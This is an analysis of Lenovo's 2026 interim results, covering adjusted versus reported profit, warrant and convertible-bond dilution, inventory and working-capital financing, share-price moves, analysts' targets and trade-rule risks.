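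If so, some of the managers who present Lenovo's adjusted profit benefit personally from the item that causes most of the adjustment. They paid for their warrants and would have lost the money if the shares had stayed at their 2025 closing price of HK$8.92. Shareholders still have reason to find out how much of the gain goes to insiders, but 刘 does not say how many warrants each holder bought.

### The case for adjusted profit

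Lenovo's adjusted profit attributable to shareholders was $1,361 million in the September quarter, $2,001 million more than the reported figure. The warrants account for $1,906 million of the difference, and all the other adjustments account for $95 million.

Leaving out the warrants makes sense for judging how well Lenovo sells computers and servers. Lenovo paid the holders nothing when it recorded the charge, and at the same end-of-September share price, the charge would have been the same even if Lenovo had sold half as many servers. Lenovo also leaves out gains on the warrants. Its annual report shows that it excluded a $230 million gain in the year to March 2026, and if it applies the same rule next quarter, adjusted profit will not include the likely gain of more than $2 billion.

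The record also does not depend on the smaller adjustments. With only the warrants added back, shareholders earned $1,266 million in the September quarter, or 4.2% of revenue. They earned $488 million on the same basis a year earlier, so profit grew 159%, almost as much as the 166% Lenovo reports for its own measure.

Lenovo's measure of adjusted profit is stricter than some because it deducts the cost of paying employees in shares, which many American technology companies leave out. That cost was $104 million in the June quarter. The quarter's adjusted profit also reflects a $126 million currency loss.

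### What else the measure leaves out

Lenovo's August filing lists seven kinds of item that it excludes. For the June quarter, they changed the result for shareholders as follows:

| Item left out | Effect on adjusted profit |
|---|---|
| Loss on warrants | +$1,690 million |
| Notional interest on convertible bonds | +$30 million |
| Write-downs of intangible assets and unfinished construction | +$22 million |
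| Write-downs of stakes in associates | +$21 million |
| Amortisation of intangible assets from acquisitions | +$14 million |
| Charges related to acquisitions | +$1 million |
| Gains on investments | –$95 million |

An associate is a company that Lenovo can influence but does not control. Amortisation spreads the cost of an asset such as a patent over the years the owner uses it.

Leaving out acquisition costs can make a company that grows by buying others look more profitable. In the June quarter, Lenovo spent $427 million in cash, net of the cash it acquired, on acquisitions that included the storage maker Infinidat. Infinidat's sales will increase adjusted profit, but adjusted profit will exclude the gradual write-off of the technology Lenovo bought with the company. So far the amounts are small.

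Lenovo's list of exclusions from adjusted profit also changes from year to year. In November 2025, Lenovo excluded a gain from a partly owned company selling new shares to other investors, and its list did not include acquisition charges or write-downs of associates. For the full year to March 2026, it excluded $285 million of restructuring costs, which are not on the August list. Some of these changes lower adjusted profit, and there is no sign that Lenovo picks exclusions just to raise it. But each change makes years harder to compare, and a company that restructures repeatedly can make a regular cost look exceptional by excluding it.

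Notional interest is a more serious omission from adjusted profit. Alat's bond pays no interest because Alat accepted the right to convert it into shares instead. That right had value when Lenovo sold the bond, so accounting rules treat part of its value as a cost of borrowing and spread it over the bond's life. In the June quarter, this added about $26 million to the bond's balance-sheet value, equivalent to an interest rate of about 5.7% a year (calculated). Adjusted profit excludes this cost, though it would have included the interest on an ordinary bond at the same rate. The excluded amount should be larger from the September quarter on, since Lenovo issued another $2 billion of interest-free convertible bonds on 25 June.

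### The cost to existing shareholders

The warrant charge is non-cash, but critics of adjusted profit can still object to ignoring it. When Lenovo sells a share for HK$11.51 that it could have sold for HK$16.35, existing shareholders lose the difference. 刘 similarly argues that the loss does not mean the business got worse, but that investors need to distinguish the profit Lenovo makes from the part that reaches its shareholders.

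Lenovo has already paid a cost of this kind in cash. In the June quarter it spent $660 million to buy back bonds due in 2029 with a face value of about $225 million. It paid nearly three times face value because the holders could have exchanged the bonds for shares that had risen sharply. Lenovo recorded $450 million of the cost directly in shareholders' equity, so that portion reduced neither reported nor adjusted profit.

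The reported loss also leaves out changes in the value of the right to convert Lenovo's bonds into shares, because Lenovo records that value only once, when it issues a bond. Alat's bond can become 1.67 billion shares at HK$9.37 each, which is more shares than the warrants cover, at a lower price. At September's record share price, those shares would have been worth about $8 billion, or $6 billion more than the $2 billion loan (calculated). The increase in that gain over the summer did not appear in Lenovo's income statement.

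Lenovo has three sets of convertible bonds. The August filing lists how many shares each set could create, so the dilution, or the reduction in existing shareholders' stake, can be calculated. Lenovo had 12.4 billion shares in issue at the end of June.

| | Price per share | Possible new shares | As a share of existing shares | Holders' gain at HK$16.35 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants | HK$11.51 | 1,150 million | 9.3% | $0.7 billion |
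| Bond due 2028 (Alat) | HK$9.37 | 1,667 million | 13.4% | $1.5 billion |
| Bonds due 2029 | HK$8.37 | 421 million | 3.4% | $0.4 billion |
| Bonds due 2033 | HK$35.74 | 438 million | 3.5% | none |
| Total | | 3,677 million | 29.6% | $2.6 billion |

The warrants and Alat's bond alone could create 2.8 billion shares. Someone who owns 1% of Lenovo now would then own about 0.81%, and Alat would own about 11%.

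But shareholders would lose less than 19% of their wealth, because Lenovo would take in about $1.7 billion if it settled all the warrants in shares, and converting Alat's bond would cancel a $2 billion debt. The last column of the table is a better measure of what existing shareholders give up. At a share price of HK$16.35, the total is $2.6 billion, or about 10% of the market value of Lenovo's existing shares. The bonds due in 2033 would cost shareholders nothing at that price, since nobody would pay HK$35.74 for a share worth less than half that. These figures leave out what Lenovo gained at the start, including the $212 million for the warrants and several years of interest-free borrowing.

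Alat can ask to convert its bond into shares early, but it receives them only when the bond matures in January 2028. If the share price is below HK$9.37 at that point, Alat will presumably want its $2 billion back instead.

Lenovo also publishes diluted earnings per share, which include much of this dilution. In the June quarter, adjusted earnings were 8.90 cents a share, or 7.39 cents diluted, which is 17% less. The difference implies about 2.5 billion additional shares. The bonds and employee share awards could account for all of them, so the diluted figure may still leave out the warrants.

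Lenovo's basic and diluted losses per share for the September quarter were both 5.17 cents, because accounting rules exclude from the diluted figure any potential shares that would reduce the loss per share.

That loss per share implies an average of about 12.4 billion shares during the quarter, excluding shares held for employees, which is roughly 300 million more than in the June quarter. Employees may have received shares, some bondholders may have converted their bonds, or warrant holders may have begun to exercise their warrants. If warrants were exercised, the warrant liability at the end of September was below $3.7 billion, and the gain from a lower share price would be smaller too.

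## How the growth is financed

Lenovo's inventory of parts and finished goods grew by almost $9 billion between March and September 2026. That is more than ten times what the company spent on equipment, buildings, patents and software in the same six months (calculated). Assembling more computers takes little new machinery, but Lenovo has to buy the parts long before customers pay. It financed most of the increase by owing more to suppliers and subcontractors, and a smaller part by borrowing.

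### The cash cycle

Suppose Lenovo buys the parts for a server on day 0. At its average speed in the June quarter, the server is sold on day 64 and the customer pays on day 129. Lenovo pays its suppliers on day 99, so it has to finance the server itself for 30 days. This gap is the cash cycle:

days of stock + days to be paid − days to pay suppliers = 64 + 65 − 99 = 30

The day counts come from the accounts Lenovo filed in August. Cost of sales was $22.5 billion over 91 days, or $247 million a day, so stock of $15.7 billion was enough for 64 days. The 99 days for suppliers is based on the same daily cost, while the figure for customers is based on daily revenue of $296 million.

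| | End of March 2026 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | $11.7 billion (58 days) | $15.7 billion (64 days) |
| Customer debts | $14.5 billion (60 days) | $19.3 billion (65 days) |
| Supplier debts | $19.2 billion (95 days) | $24.4 billion (99 days) |
| Cash cycle | 23 days | 30 days |
| Money tied up | $7.0 billion | $10.6 billion |

(The day counts and the last row are calculations. Those for March assume that the quarter's gross margin equalled the 15.7% average for October to March.)

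In its annual report, Lenovo puts its cash cycle at 17 days for the year to March 2026, up from 2 days the year before. Lenovo evidently uses a somewhat different method, but the cycle has lengthened on either method.

The simple formula leaves out Lenovo's dealings with subcontractors. Lenovo supplies components to contract manufacturers on credit, then buys back the finished products. At the end of June, it had $7.2 billion of "other receivables", mainly from subcontractors, and $11.4 billion of "other payables", mostly to subcontractors. The $4.2 billion difference equals about 17 days of costs, and including it would shorten the June cycle to roughly 13 days.

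### Profit and cash

Lenovo's operating cash flow fell to $382 million in the June quarter from $1,219 million a year earlier, although adjusted profit nearly tripled. Before changes in inventory and in money owed to and by the company, the business generated $2.25 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier (calculated). But increases in inventory and receivables used $10.35 billion, and higher debts to suppliers and others offset only $8.81 billion of that. Interest and tax used another $336 million.

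Operating cash flow was $1.99 billion in the half-year to September, 28% less than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网, which lists the decline among the risks in the results. The whole decline came in the June quarter. Cash flow in the September quarter was $1.61 billion, about 4% more than a year earlier (calculated).

Lenovo was left with $1.6 billion of cash even though its inventory grew by another $4.8 billion, to $20.6 billion. It helped that receivables rose only 3%, to $19.9 billion, while revenue rose 12%. But adjusted operating profit of $1.9 billion could not have paid for the extra inventory and still left that much cash, so suppliers, subcontractors and customers paying in advance must have supplied most of the money. The balance-sheet totals in Legend Holdings' notice are consistent with this. Excluding warrants, Lenovo's liabilities rose by about $5.4 billion in the quarter,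 slightly more than its inventory did.

By September, Lenovo had 75 days of stock and was waiting 60 days for its customers. If supplier debts accounted for the whole $5.4 billion, the cash cycle was about 27 days. If they didn't grow at all, it was about 47. (These are calculations that assume no one had exercised any warrants.)

### Why Lenovo holds so much stock

A year earlier, Lenovo had $8.6 billion of inventory, or 46 days' worth, according to its *2025/26 Interim Report*. At 46 days, it would have needed only about $12.6 billion in September 2026, some $8 billion less than the $20.6 billion it held. Expected growth can explain only part of the difference, because for $20.6 billion to last just 46 days, cost of sales would have to jump from $25 billion in the September quarter to $41 billion in the next. Higher memory prices explain some of the rest, because the inventory includes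 recent purchases at high prices while cost of sales still includes older, cheaper parts.

Lenovo may have bought parts early because it feared shortages later. Between March and June, its inventory of raw materials and unfinished products rose from $7.0 billion to $10.0 billion, which was almost three quarters of the total increase. Finished goods rose by only $1.1 billion, and would have grown faster if unsold laptops had been the main problem. Yang's statement, reported by 张, that deliveries depend on the supply of memory and chips is also consistent with early buying. A shortage can also add to inventory directly, because a $4 million rack waiting for one cheap component stays on Lenovo's books at nearly its full cost.

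But parts bought early can lose value. Most of the AI server pipeline is not known to be firm orders, and if a customer delays, Lenovo may be left with GPUs just as Nvidia releases faster ones. A fall in memory prices could cost Lenovo even more. Suppose $5 billion of the stock is memory and its price falls 30%. A rival could then buy the same memory for $1.5 billion less, and Lenovo might have to match the rival's prices. That $1.5 billion would equal more than three quarters of Lenovo's adjusted operating profit for the September quarter.

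Much of this loss might never appear as a write-down, which accounting rules require only when a company expects to sell the finished product for less than its cost. If Lenovo could still sell its servers at a small profit, the loss would appear as a lower margin in later quarters.

Lenovo also carries some risk on PCs it has already shipped. Its accounts include a $3.8 billion allowance for discounts, rebates, returns and "price protection", up from $3.2 billion in March. Under price protection, a maker that cuts its prices compensates distributors for their unsold machines. If overstocked shops force PC prices down, Lenovo may have to pay for part of the fall.

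Inventory write-downs have already increased. Lenovo set aside $155 million against its inventory in the June quarter, compared with a $4 million reversal a year earlier, and did not explain the change in its August filing. For the half-year, the amount was about $332 million, up from $79 million, according to 21st Century Business Herald figures cited by 凤凰网. That amount has grown faster than inventory, but is still only 1.6% of it. Lenovo deducts write-downs from adjusted profit, so its record result already reflects them.

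Stock bought for signed orders at agreed prices is fairly safe, but buying in the hope of orders relies on the shortage continuing. Lenovo did not say in August how much of its stock was of each kind. Early buying is the better explanation because parts make up a large share of the stock, but the purchases may still be risky.

### Late payers and factoring

Customers were slower to pay in the June quarter. Overdue debts rose from $590 million to $1,055 million, or from 4.2% of trade receivables to 5.6%. Lenovo's allowance for bad debts hardly changed, at $211 million. This is less worrying because 60% of the overdue amount was no more than 30 days late, and debts more than 90 days late rose only from $121 million to $138 million. Insurance also limits the possible loss if Cheng is right that it covers nearly all customer debts.

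Lenovo sells some of its invoices to banks before customers pay, a practice called factoring. For example, a bank might pay $9.85 million today for a $10 million invoice due in 90 days. Lenovo would get its money three months early at a cost of $150,000, and the bank would collect from the customer.

Factoring, the sale of customer invoices for cash, cost Lenovo $117 million in the June quarter. That was more than half of its $218 million in finance costs, and more than it paid or accrued on its bank loans, notes and convertible bonds combined. Lenovo says it uses factoring to improve "balance sheet efficiency". Once it sells an invoice outright, it no longer counts the invoice as money owed by a customer, and it does not count the cash it receives as borrowing.

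If banks charge between 5% and 7% a year, the $117 million quarterly cost would mean they hold about $7 billion to $9 billion of Lenovo's invoices at any one time. This estimate is rough because the rates are assumed and some of the cost may be fees. The estimated amount is more than Lenovo's total reported borrowings of $6.3 billion. If the banks stopped buying invoices, Lenovo would have to replace the money, and its operating cash flow would fall while customer debts built up again.

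Lenovo does not seem to have used much more factoring to improve its June cash flow. Factoring costs rose 11% from a year earlier while revenue rose 43%, so unless factoring rates fell sharply, the value of the invoices it sold grew more slowly than sales.

### Suppliers and trade credit

Lenovo is also taking longer to pay its suppliers. Unpaid bills more than 60 days old rose by about half between March and June, from $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion, while all unpaid bills rose 22%. Some suppliers may have agreed to longer terms, which a large buyer can often negotiate.

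Banks also help finance these purchases through trade credit lines. Typically, a bank promises to pay the supplier on a set date and Lenovo repays the bank. Lenovo was using $7.8 billion of these lines at the end of June, up from $4.9 billion in March. The banks raised the limit from $7.2 billion to $9.2 billion, but Lenovo's use grew faster, so the unused part shrank from $2.3 billion to $1.4 billion. Lenovo does not include this credit in its reported borrowings, although the credit also depends on banks' willingness to lend.

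Supplier credit grows easily with sales but can shrink quickly. At June's costs, losing ten days of it would reduce Lenovo's cash by about $2.5 billion (calculated). A fall in sales would be harder to manage, because bills for parts would keep arriving for several months while new sales brought in less money.

Lenovo had $6.1 billion of cash in reserve at the end of June and about $5.7 billion of unused loan facilities. One of these facilities, for $2 billion, expires in July 2027. Lenovo said it was confident that its facilities were sufficient and that it met all its banks' conditions.

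### The June 2026 bond

On 25 June, Lenovo raised $2 billion from professional investors through a seven-year convertible bond that pays no interest. It said it would use the money for repaying existing debt, buying back shares and general corporate purposes. It used about a third of the money that same day to buy back bonds due in 2029, which pay 2.5% interest.

Like Alat, the investors accepted conversion rights instead of interest. Lenovo values these rights at $494 million in its accounts and records the remaining $1,485 million, after issuing costs, as debt. At an interest rate of about 4.3%, $1,485 million would grow to $2 billion over seven years. An ordinary $2 billion bond at that rate would cost Lenovo $87 million a year in cash interest (calculated).

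Investors can demand that Lenovo repay them at face value in June 2030, before the full seven years are up. They will probably do so if the share price is far below the conversion price of HK$35.74 and they can earn interest elsewhere.

Lenovo went from net cash of $242 million in March to net debt of $179 million in June. Those figures use the balance-sheet value of its bonds, which is lower than the amount Lenovo would have to repay. At the bonds' face value, it had net debt of about $36 million in March and $915 million in June (calculated). Even $915 million is small for a company with $27 billion of quarterly revenue, but net debt excludes factoring, trade credit and supplier debts, which involve much more money.

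Lenovo has little equity to absorb losses. Total equity fell from 14.8% of assets in March to 9.5% in September. Most of that fall comes from the warrants. If they were counted as equity, the September figure would be about 14% (calculated).

### Research, equipment and acquisitions

Lenovo spent $794 million on research and development in the September quarter, 37% more than a year earlier but only 2.6% of revenue. Research spending reduces operating profit immediately, so Lenovo's record adjusted profit already reflects it.

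Lenovo's capital spending, which covers equipment, construction and intangible assets such as patents, was about $1.86 billion in the year to March 2026, 61% more than the year before (calculated from Lenovo's cash flow statement). Operating cash flow was more than twice that, at $4.02 billion. In the June quarter, capital spending fell to $374 million from $468 million a year earlier, mainly because Lenovo bought fewer patents and less technology. The $374 million was still nearly all of the quarter's operating cash flow of $382 million.

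Lenovo therefore had to pay for its acquisitions from its cash reserves or new borrowing. Infinidat cost $410 million, and Phoenix Technologies EMEA, which develops the built-in software that starts a computer, cost $50 million. Lenovo's net payment for acquisitions in the quarter was $427 million, almost the same as its $421 million swing from net cash to net debt.

Infinidat brought in $55 million of revenue and $2.1 million of pre-tax profit in its first quarter under Lenovo. About 70% of the price Lenovo paid was goodwill, the amount above the value of Infinidat's identifiable assets. Lenovo will have to write off some of that goodwill if Infinidat does much worse than expected.

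The September quarter was easier to finance. 凤凰网 reports that free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was about $1.2 billion. That is more than twice the final dividend shareholders approved in July, which totals about $536 million (calculated from HK33.7 cents a share).

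## The share price, the $100 billion target and the risks to growth

Lenovo published its results during Hong Kong's midday break on 19 November, and its shares fell more than 13% when trading resumed, according to 中新经纬's *V观财报｜联想集团午后一度跌超13%* (2026). They recovered more than half of that loss and closed down 5.5%. The next day they rose slightly despite a sharp sell-off across the Hong Kong market, according to IT-Times' *Lenovo Q2* (2026). On 23 November they gained about 7.6%.

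| Date | Lenovo share price |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | HK$8.92 |
| 8 July 2026 | HK$22.32 |
| 18 September (highest close of the year) | HK$37.58 |
| 18 November (day before the results) | about HK$17.20 (calculated) |
| 19 November | HK$16.25 |
| 20 November | HK$16.35 |
| 23 November (afternoon) | HK$17.59 |

Within two trading days, the shares were above their pre-results price and worth nearly twice as much as at the start of the year. They had fallen about 54% earlier, between 18 September and 18 November.

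### Why the shares had already halved

Memory prices contributed heavily to both the rise and the fall in Lenovo's shares. On 9 July, Morgan Stanley upgraded Lenovo and raised its target price from HK$14.20 to HK$30. It argued that customers in earlier shortages put off buying because they expected memory to get cheaper, so computer makers couldn't pass on their costs. This time, it said, AI had tightened supply for years ahead and customers had stopped waiting, so Lenovo could raise its prices and keep its margins. 李 reports that the shares had already gained 82% in two months while Hong Kong's main index fell 9%.

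Barclays took a much gloomier view of similar price increases in October, when it downgraded Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the storage maker NetApp. It saw no meaningful turning point in companies' AI spending and said the three were increasing sales by charging customers more for scarce memory. Lenovo was not one of the three, but its shares fell about 15% on the morning of 15 October, according to 李. New figures also showed that the PC market had shrunk by a fifth.

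On 20 October Lenovo's shares fell over 10%, to their lowest since early August, according to 每日经济新闻's *联想集团港股跌超10%，股价创8月初以来新低* (2026). IT-Times' *Hardware-Sektor im Check* (2026) reports that the whole Hong Kong market was very weak that day. Two days later Lenovo's shares lost nearly 8% amid more poor PC figures and fears that newer AI cloud companies would default on their debts. On 30 October they fell another 7.9% after Intel warned of weaker PC demand and investors questioned the returns on AI spending, according to Baarz (2026), in *Lenovo Aktie*.

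Together, these four falls cut the share price by roughly 35% (calculated from the reported falls, some of them measured during the trading day). Much of the decline therefore came on other days, and no single event explains it. Dilution was another concern, and on 21 October Citi cut its target price by 20% to HK$40 because Lenovo's warrants and convertible bonds could create so many new shares.

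Banks seem to have been less worried than shareholders. In October Lenovo was seeking a five-year, $2 billion loan to replace more expensive debt, according to 东方财富网's *联想系港股受行业寒意冲击跌逾7%* (2026). The interest rate on offer was 0.75 percentage points above a US benchmark rate, down from at least 1.1 points on a similar loan in 2022. Both groups could have been judging the company sensibly, because a bank only needs to be repaid, while a shareholder who paid HK$37 needed years of growth.

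### What analysts said after the results

The reported loss was much larger than forecast, but the brokers based their assessments on adjusted profit, which beat the average forecast by 12% to 19%, depending on which forecasts each broker used.

| Broker | Rating | Target price | Above the price on 23 November (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | Buy | HK$40 | 127% |
| CLSA | Outperform | HK$43.30 | 146% |
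| Morgan Stanley | Overweight | HK$49 | 179% |
| Goldman Sachs | Buy | HK$51 | 190% |

The main disappointment was gross margin, which fell to 16.0% from 16.5% in the June quarter and was lower than Citi and the market had expected, according to 智通财经's *花旗：维持联想集团(00992)目标价40港元及“买入”评级* (2026). Goldman Sachs considered the margin roughly in line with forecasts and attributed it to expensive memory and a larger share of AI servers, according to 智通财经's *高盛：予联想集团(00992)目标价51港元 评级“买入* (2026). Morgan Stanley expected other analysts to raise their profit forecasts moderately over the next year, according to 智通财经's *大摩：联想集团(00992)次财季收入及经调整纯利均胜预期* (2026).

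Confidence in Lenovo fell even as its expected profit rose. CLSA raised its forecasts of Lenovo's adjusted profit by 11% for the current financial year and 6% for the next, but cut its target price from HK$49.50 to HK$43.30 because it now values the shares at 15 times annual earnings instead of 18. At the market price CLSA used, the shares traded at only about 5.6 times its forecast of earnings for the year to March 2028, according to 格隆汇's *联想集团股价大涨近8% 中信里昂称估值具备吸引力* (2026). At September's peak, they would have traded at about 13 times the same earnings (calculated).

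CLSA's profit forecast and target price imply about 16.1 billion shares, roughly what Lenovo would have if every warrant and convertible bond became shares (calculated), so dilution cannot explain why that multiple is so low. The low multiple suggests that investors expect profits to fall short of CLSA's forecast or not to last.

Target prices are weak evidence that the shares are cheap. CLSA raised its target from HK$48.70 to HK$49.50 on 20 October, the day the shares fell more than 10%, as 智通财经's *里昂：上调联想集团(00992)目标价至49.5港元* (2026) reported. But analysts have been too cautious about the business itself. In July, Morgan Stanley expected the infrastructure group to supply about 35% of Lenovo's profit by the year to March 2029, yet the group already supplied 35% of the three groups' operating profit in the September quarter.

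### The $100 billion target

Yang had set a target of $100 billion in annual revenue within two years. 李 reports that in November he said he was confident of reaching it a year early, in the year to March 2027. 张 quotes him calling it a certainty.

He has good reason to be confident. Lenovo's revenue was $57.2 billion in the first half of the year, so it needs another $42.8 billion in the second to reach $100 billion. Revenue in the second half of the previous year was $43.8 billion, which means Lenovo would reach the target even if sales fell 2%. It needs to average $21.4 billion a quarter, compared with $30.2 billion in the September quarter.

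Lenovo might reach the $100 billion target even if PC sales collapsed. If infrastructure and services revenue stayed at September-quarter levels, and sales between the groups also held constant, Lenovo would need only about $8.5 billion a quarter from devices, half of what the devices group brought in that quarter. Higher memory prices also help Lenovo reach the target.

Brokers expect Lenovo to pass the $100 billion target. The Chinese broker Shenwan Hongyuan forecasts $111.0 billion, according to 智通财经's *申万宏源：维持联想集团(00992)“买入”评级* (2026), and CLSA forecasts $118.7 billion.

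| | Revenue, year to March 2027 | Second-half revenue needed | Change on a year earlier | Second-half adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's target | $100 billion | $42.8 billion | –2% | |
| Shenwan Hongyuan | $111.0 billion | $53.8 billion | 23% | $2.0 billion |
| CLSA | $118.7 billion | $61.5 billion | 40% | $2.7 billion |

The broker Shenwan Hongyuan recommends buying Lenovo's shares, but its forecast implies that adjusted profit will fall by about 18% in the second half, given the $2.4 billion Lenovo made in the first.

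CLSA expects growth to slow after that, with revenue rising 23% in the year to March 2028 and about 10% the year after. Its figures also imply that adjusted profit, which was 4.5% of revenue in the September quarter, will fall from 4.3% for this year as a whole to about 4.0% in two years' time. Slower growth and thinner margins could disappoint investors even if Lenovo meets the $100 billion target.

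### Will demand last?

Yang argues that demand will last because companies and individuals have only begun to use their private data with AI. He told reporters in November that AI had so far relied mostly on public information. A bank might, for example, have an AI system check every loan file, or a factory might have one read its maintenance records. Models would then process far more information every day, which would take more computing power for inference, the use of a model after its training.

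Lenovo's managers also told CLSA that companies were moving from trials to full use of AI, and that they expected demand from all types of customer to hold up in 2028 and beyond. *Lenovo Leader Calls Data Center Backlash A ‘Constraint’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Lenovo's North America president, Ryan McCurdy, said in August he had seen no slowdown in AI demand, but counted local opposition to data centres among the obstacles to growth. In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area.

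The private-data argument is plausible, and it suits Lenovo because companies often want to keep sensitive files on their own machines. But server sales may not grow as fast as AI use. If a new model needs half as much computing for each loan file, a bank can check twice as many files on the servers it already has. Some of the work could also run on AI PCs, which would help Lenovo's devices group more than its server business.

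Some of Lenovo's growth is consistent with Barclays' doubts about company spending. By the earlier estimates, higher prices accounted for roughly $2 billion of the growth in ordinary servers and storage, and most of the rest came from Lenovo's larger market share. That is good for Lenovo but weak evidence of demand for AI. The growth in GPU server sales is better evidence, though those sales started from a small base.

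The new AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, are the other main worry. In Morningstar's *Lenovo Group Ltd Analysis*, analyst Jing Jie Yu titled his note on the results "Server Demand Remains Strong, but Longer-Term Neocloud Investment Risks Loom". Shenwan Hongyuan also thinks a neocloud debt crisis could affect some new orders, though it expects other cloud providers and ordinary companies to keep buying. It considers the market too pessimistic about Lenovo's next two to three years, but it treats the $80 billion pipeline as orders in hand.

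CLSA reports that neoclouds supplied less than 15% of the infrastructure group's revenue in the September quarter, or at most $1.7 billion. Losing all of it would have reduced Lenovo's total revenue by less than 6%. Citi described Lenovo's direct exposure to high-risk customers as very limited, partly because Lenovo insures what they owe.

Lenovo's future growth depends more on neoclouds than its current sales do. Managers expect neoclouds' share of the group's revenue to stay below 20% in the near term. At the September quarter's revenue, that would limit sales to neoclouds to about $2.3 billion a quarter. If neoclouds account for a large part of the pipeline, either those deals will take years to deliver or Lenovo will have to sell much more to other customers.

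### Competition and margins

Profit could fall even if demand holds up. 凤凰网 reports that Cheng acknowledged the infrastructure group had earned substantial profits for only about three quarters, and that investors' main question was whether those profits would last. His managers told CLSA that they expected the group's operating margin to stay at 9.6% or higher, helped by corporate customers, storage and liquid cooling.

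That depends on which customers grow fastest. The Chinese broker CITIC Securities estimated in October that the business with company customers could earn an operating margin of 15% to 17% or more, according to 金融界's *中信证券：联想集团ISG持续高景气 新云客户风险无忧* (2026). If it already earned 16% on about 27% of the group's revenue, cloud customers would bring in a margin of about 7%. Should cloud customers then grow to 85% of revenue, the group's margin would fall to about 8.5%, with no change in prices or costs. (These are illustrative calculations.)

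Competition is likely to increase when memory becomes easier to buy. Morgan Stanley thought in July that Lenovo could secure parts more reliably than most rivals because of its size, its long relationships with suppliers and its access to Chinese memory makers. Those advantages matter most in a shortage. Once the shortage ends, some of Lenovo's new customers may return to Dell or Supermicro for a lower price.

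Lenovo's managers have said memory prices may never return to their early 2025 level. They expect higher PC prices to make up for most of the fall in shipments until sales start recovering in the second half of 2027. That would protect devices revenue, but only if buyers keep paying those prices for another year.

### Exposure to trade rules

Lenovo is based in Beijing but depends on foreign markets for most of its revenue. In the June quarter, each of its four regions contributed between 18% and 37% of revenue, according to its August filing. Revenue grew 58% in the Americas (which includes the United States), 53% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 28% in Asia outside China and 25% in China. These rates and the company's overall growth of 43% imply that China supplied about a fifth of revenue (calculated).

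US export controls limit which advanced GPUs companies can sell in China. They matter to Lenovo because its main AI servers use Nvidia chips. For the June quarter, Lenovo left GPU sales in China out of the year-earlier figure, which can make AI server growth look much faster. For example, if AI server sales were $500 million in 2025, including $200 million in China, and $700 million in 2026, all of it elsewhere, growth would be 133% without the Chinese sales and 40% with them.

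A newer rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers data centres outside China. Since 19 November, the day of Lenovo's results, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). For example, a cloud company in Malaysia that orders 50 Nvidia racks from Lenovo and plans to rent most of them to a Chinese AI developer may now need a licence first. A late licence would delay Lenovo's revenue, and if the US refuses the licence, the customer may cancel.

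Shenwan Hongyuan lists the BIS rule among several events affecting approvals and delivery timing, but still considers underlying demand solid. Lenovo has not published how much of its pipeline comes from data centres with large Chinese customers, so outsiders cannot estimate the revenue at risk. The rule should matter less for servers that American companies buy for their own use.

In October, a proposal from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also lowered Lenovo's share price. It would allow only laboratories in the United States, or in countries that recognise American laboratories, to test electronic devices for the US market. CLSA expected that manufacturers would have to move some testing out of China, which would raise costs, according to 智通财经's *里昂：维持联想集团(00992)“跑赢大市”评级* (2026). CLSA estimated that 20% to 30% of Lenovo's PC and phone sales came from the United States. That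 would be $3.5 billion to $5.2 billion in the September quarter (calculated from devices revenue). CLSA thought the shares had fallen too far, and the proposal would also affect any rival that tests its products in China.

Tariffs could cost Lenovo more than testing. Shenwan Hongyuan lists them as a risk, and Lenovo's low margins leave little room to absorb them. On a laptop with an import value of $700 and a profit of $50, a 10% tariff would cost $70, so Lenovo would lose money unless it raised the price. Tariffs on Chinese goods would affect its servers less because, according to CLSA, Lenovo already makes servers for the US market in Mexico and the United States. Any US tariff on Mexican goods would still affect the servers made in Mexico, so the larger North Carolina site could help Lenovo avoid tariffs as well as deliver quickly.
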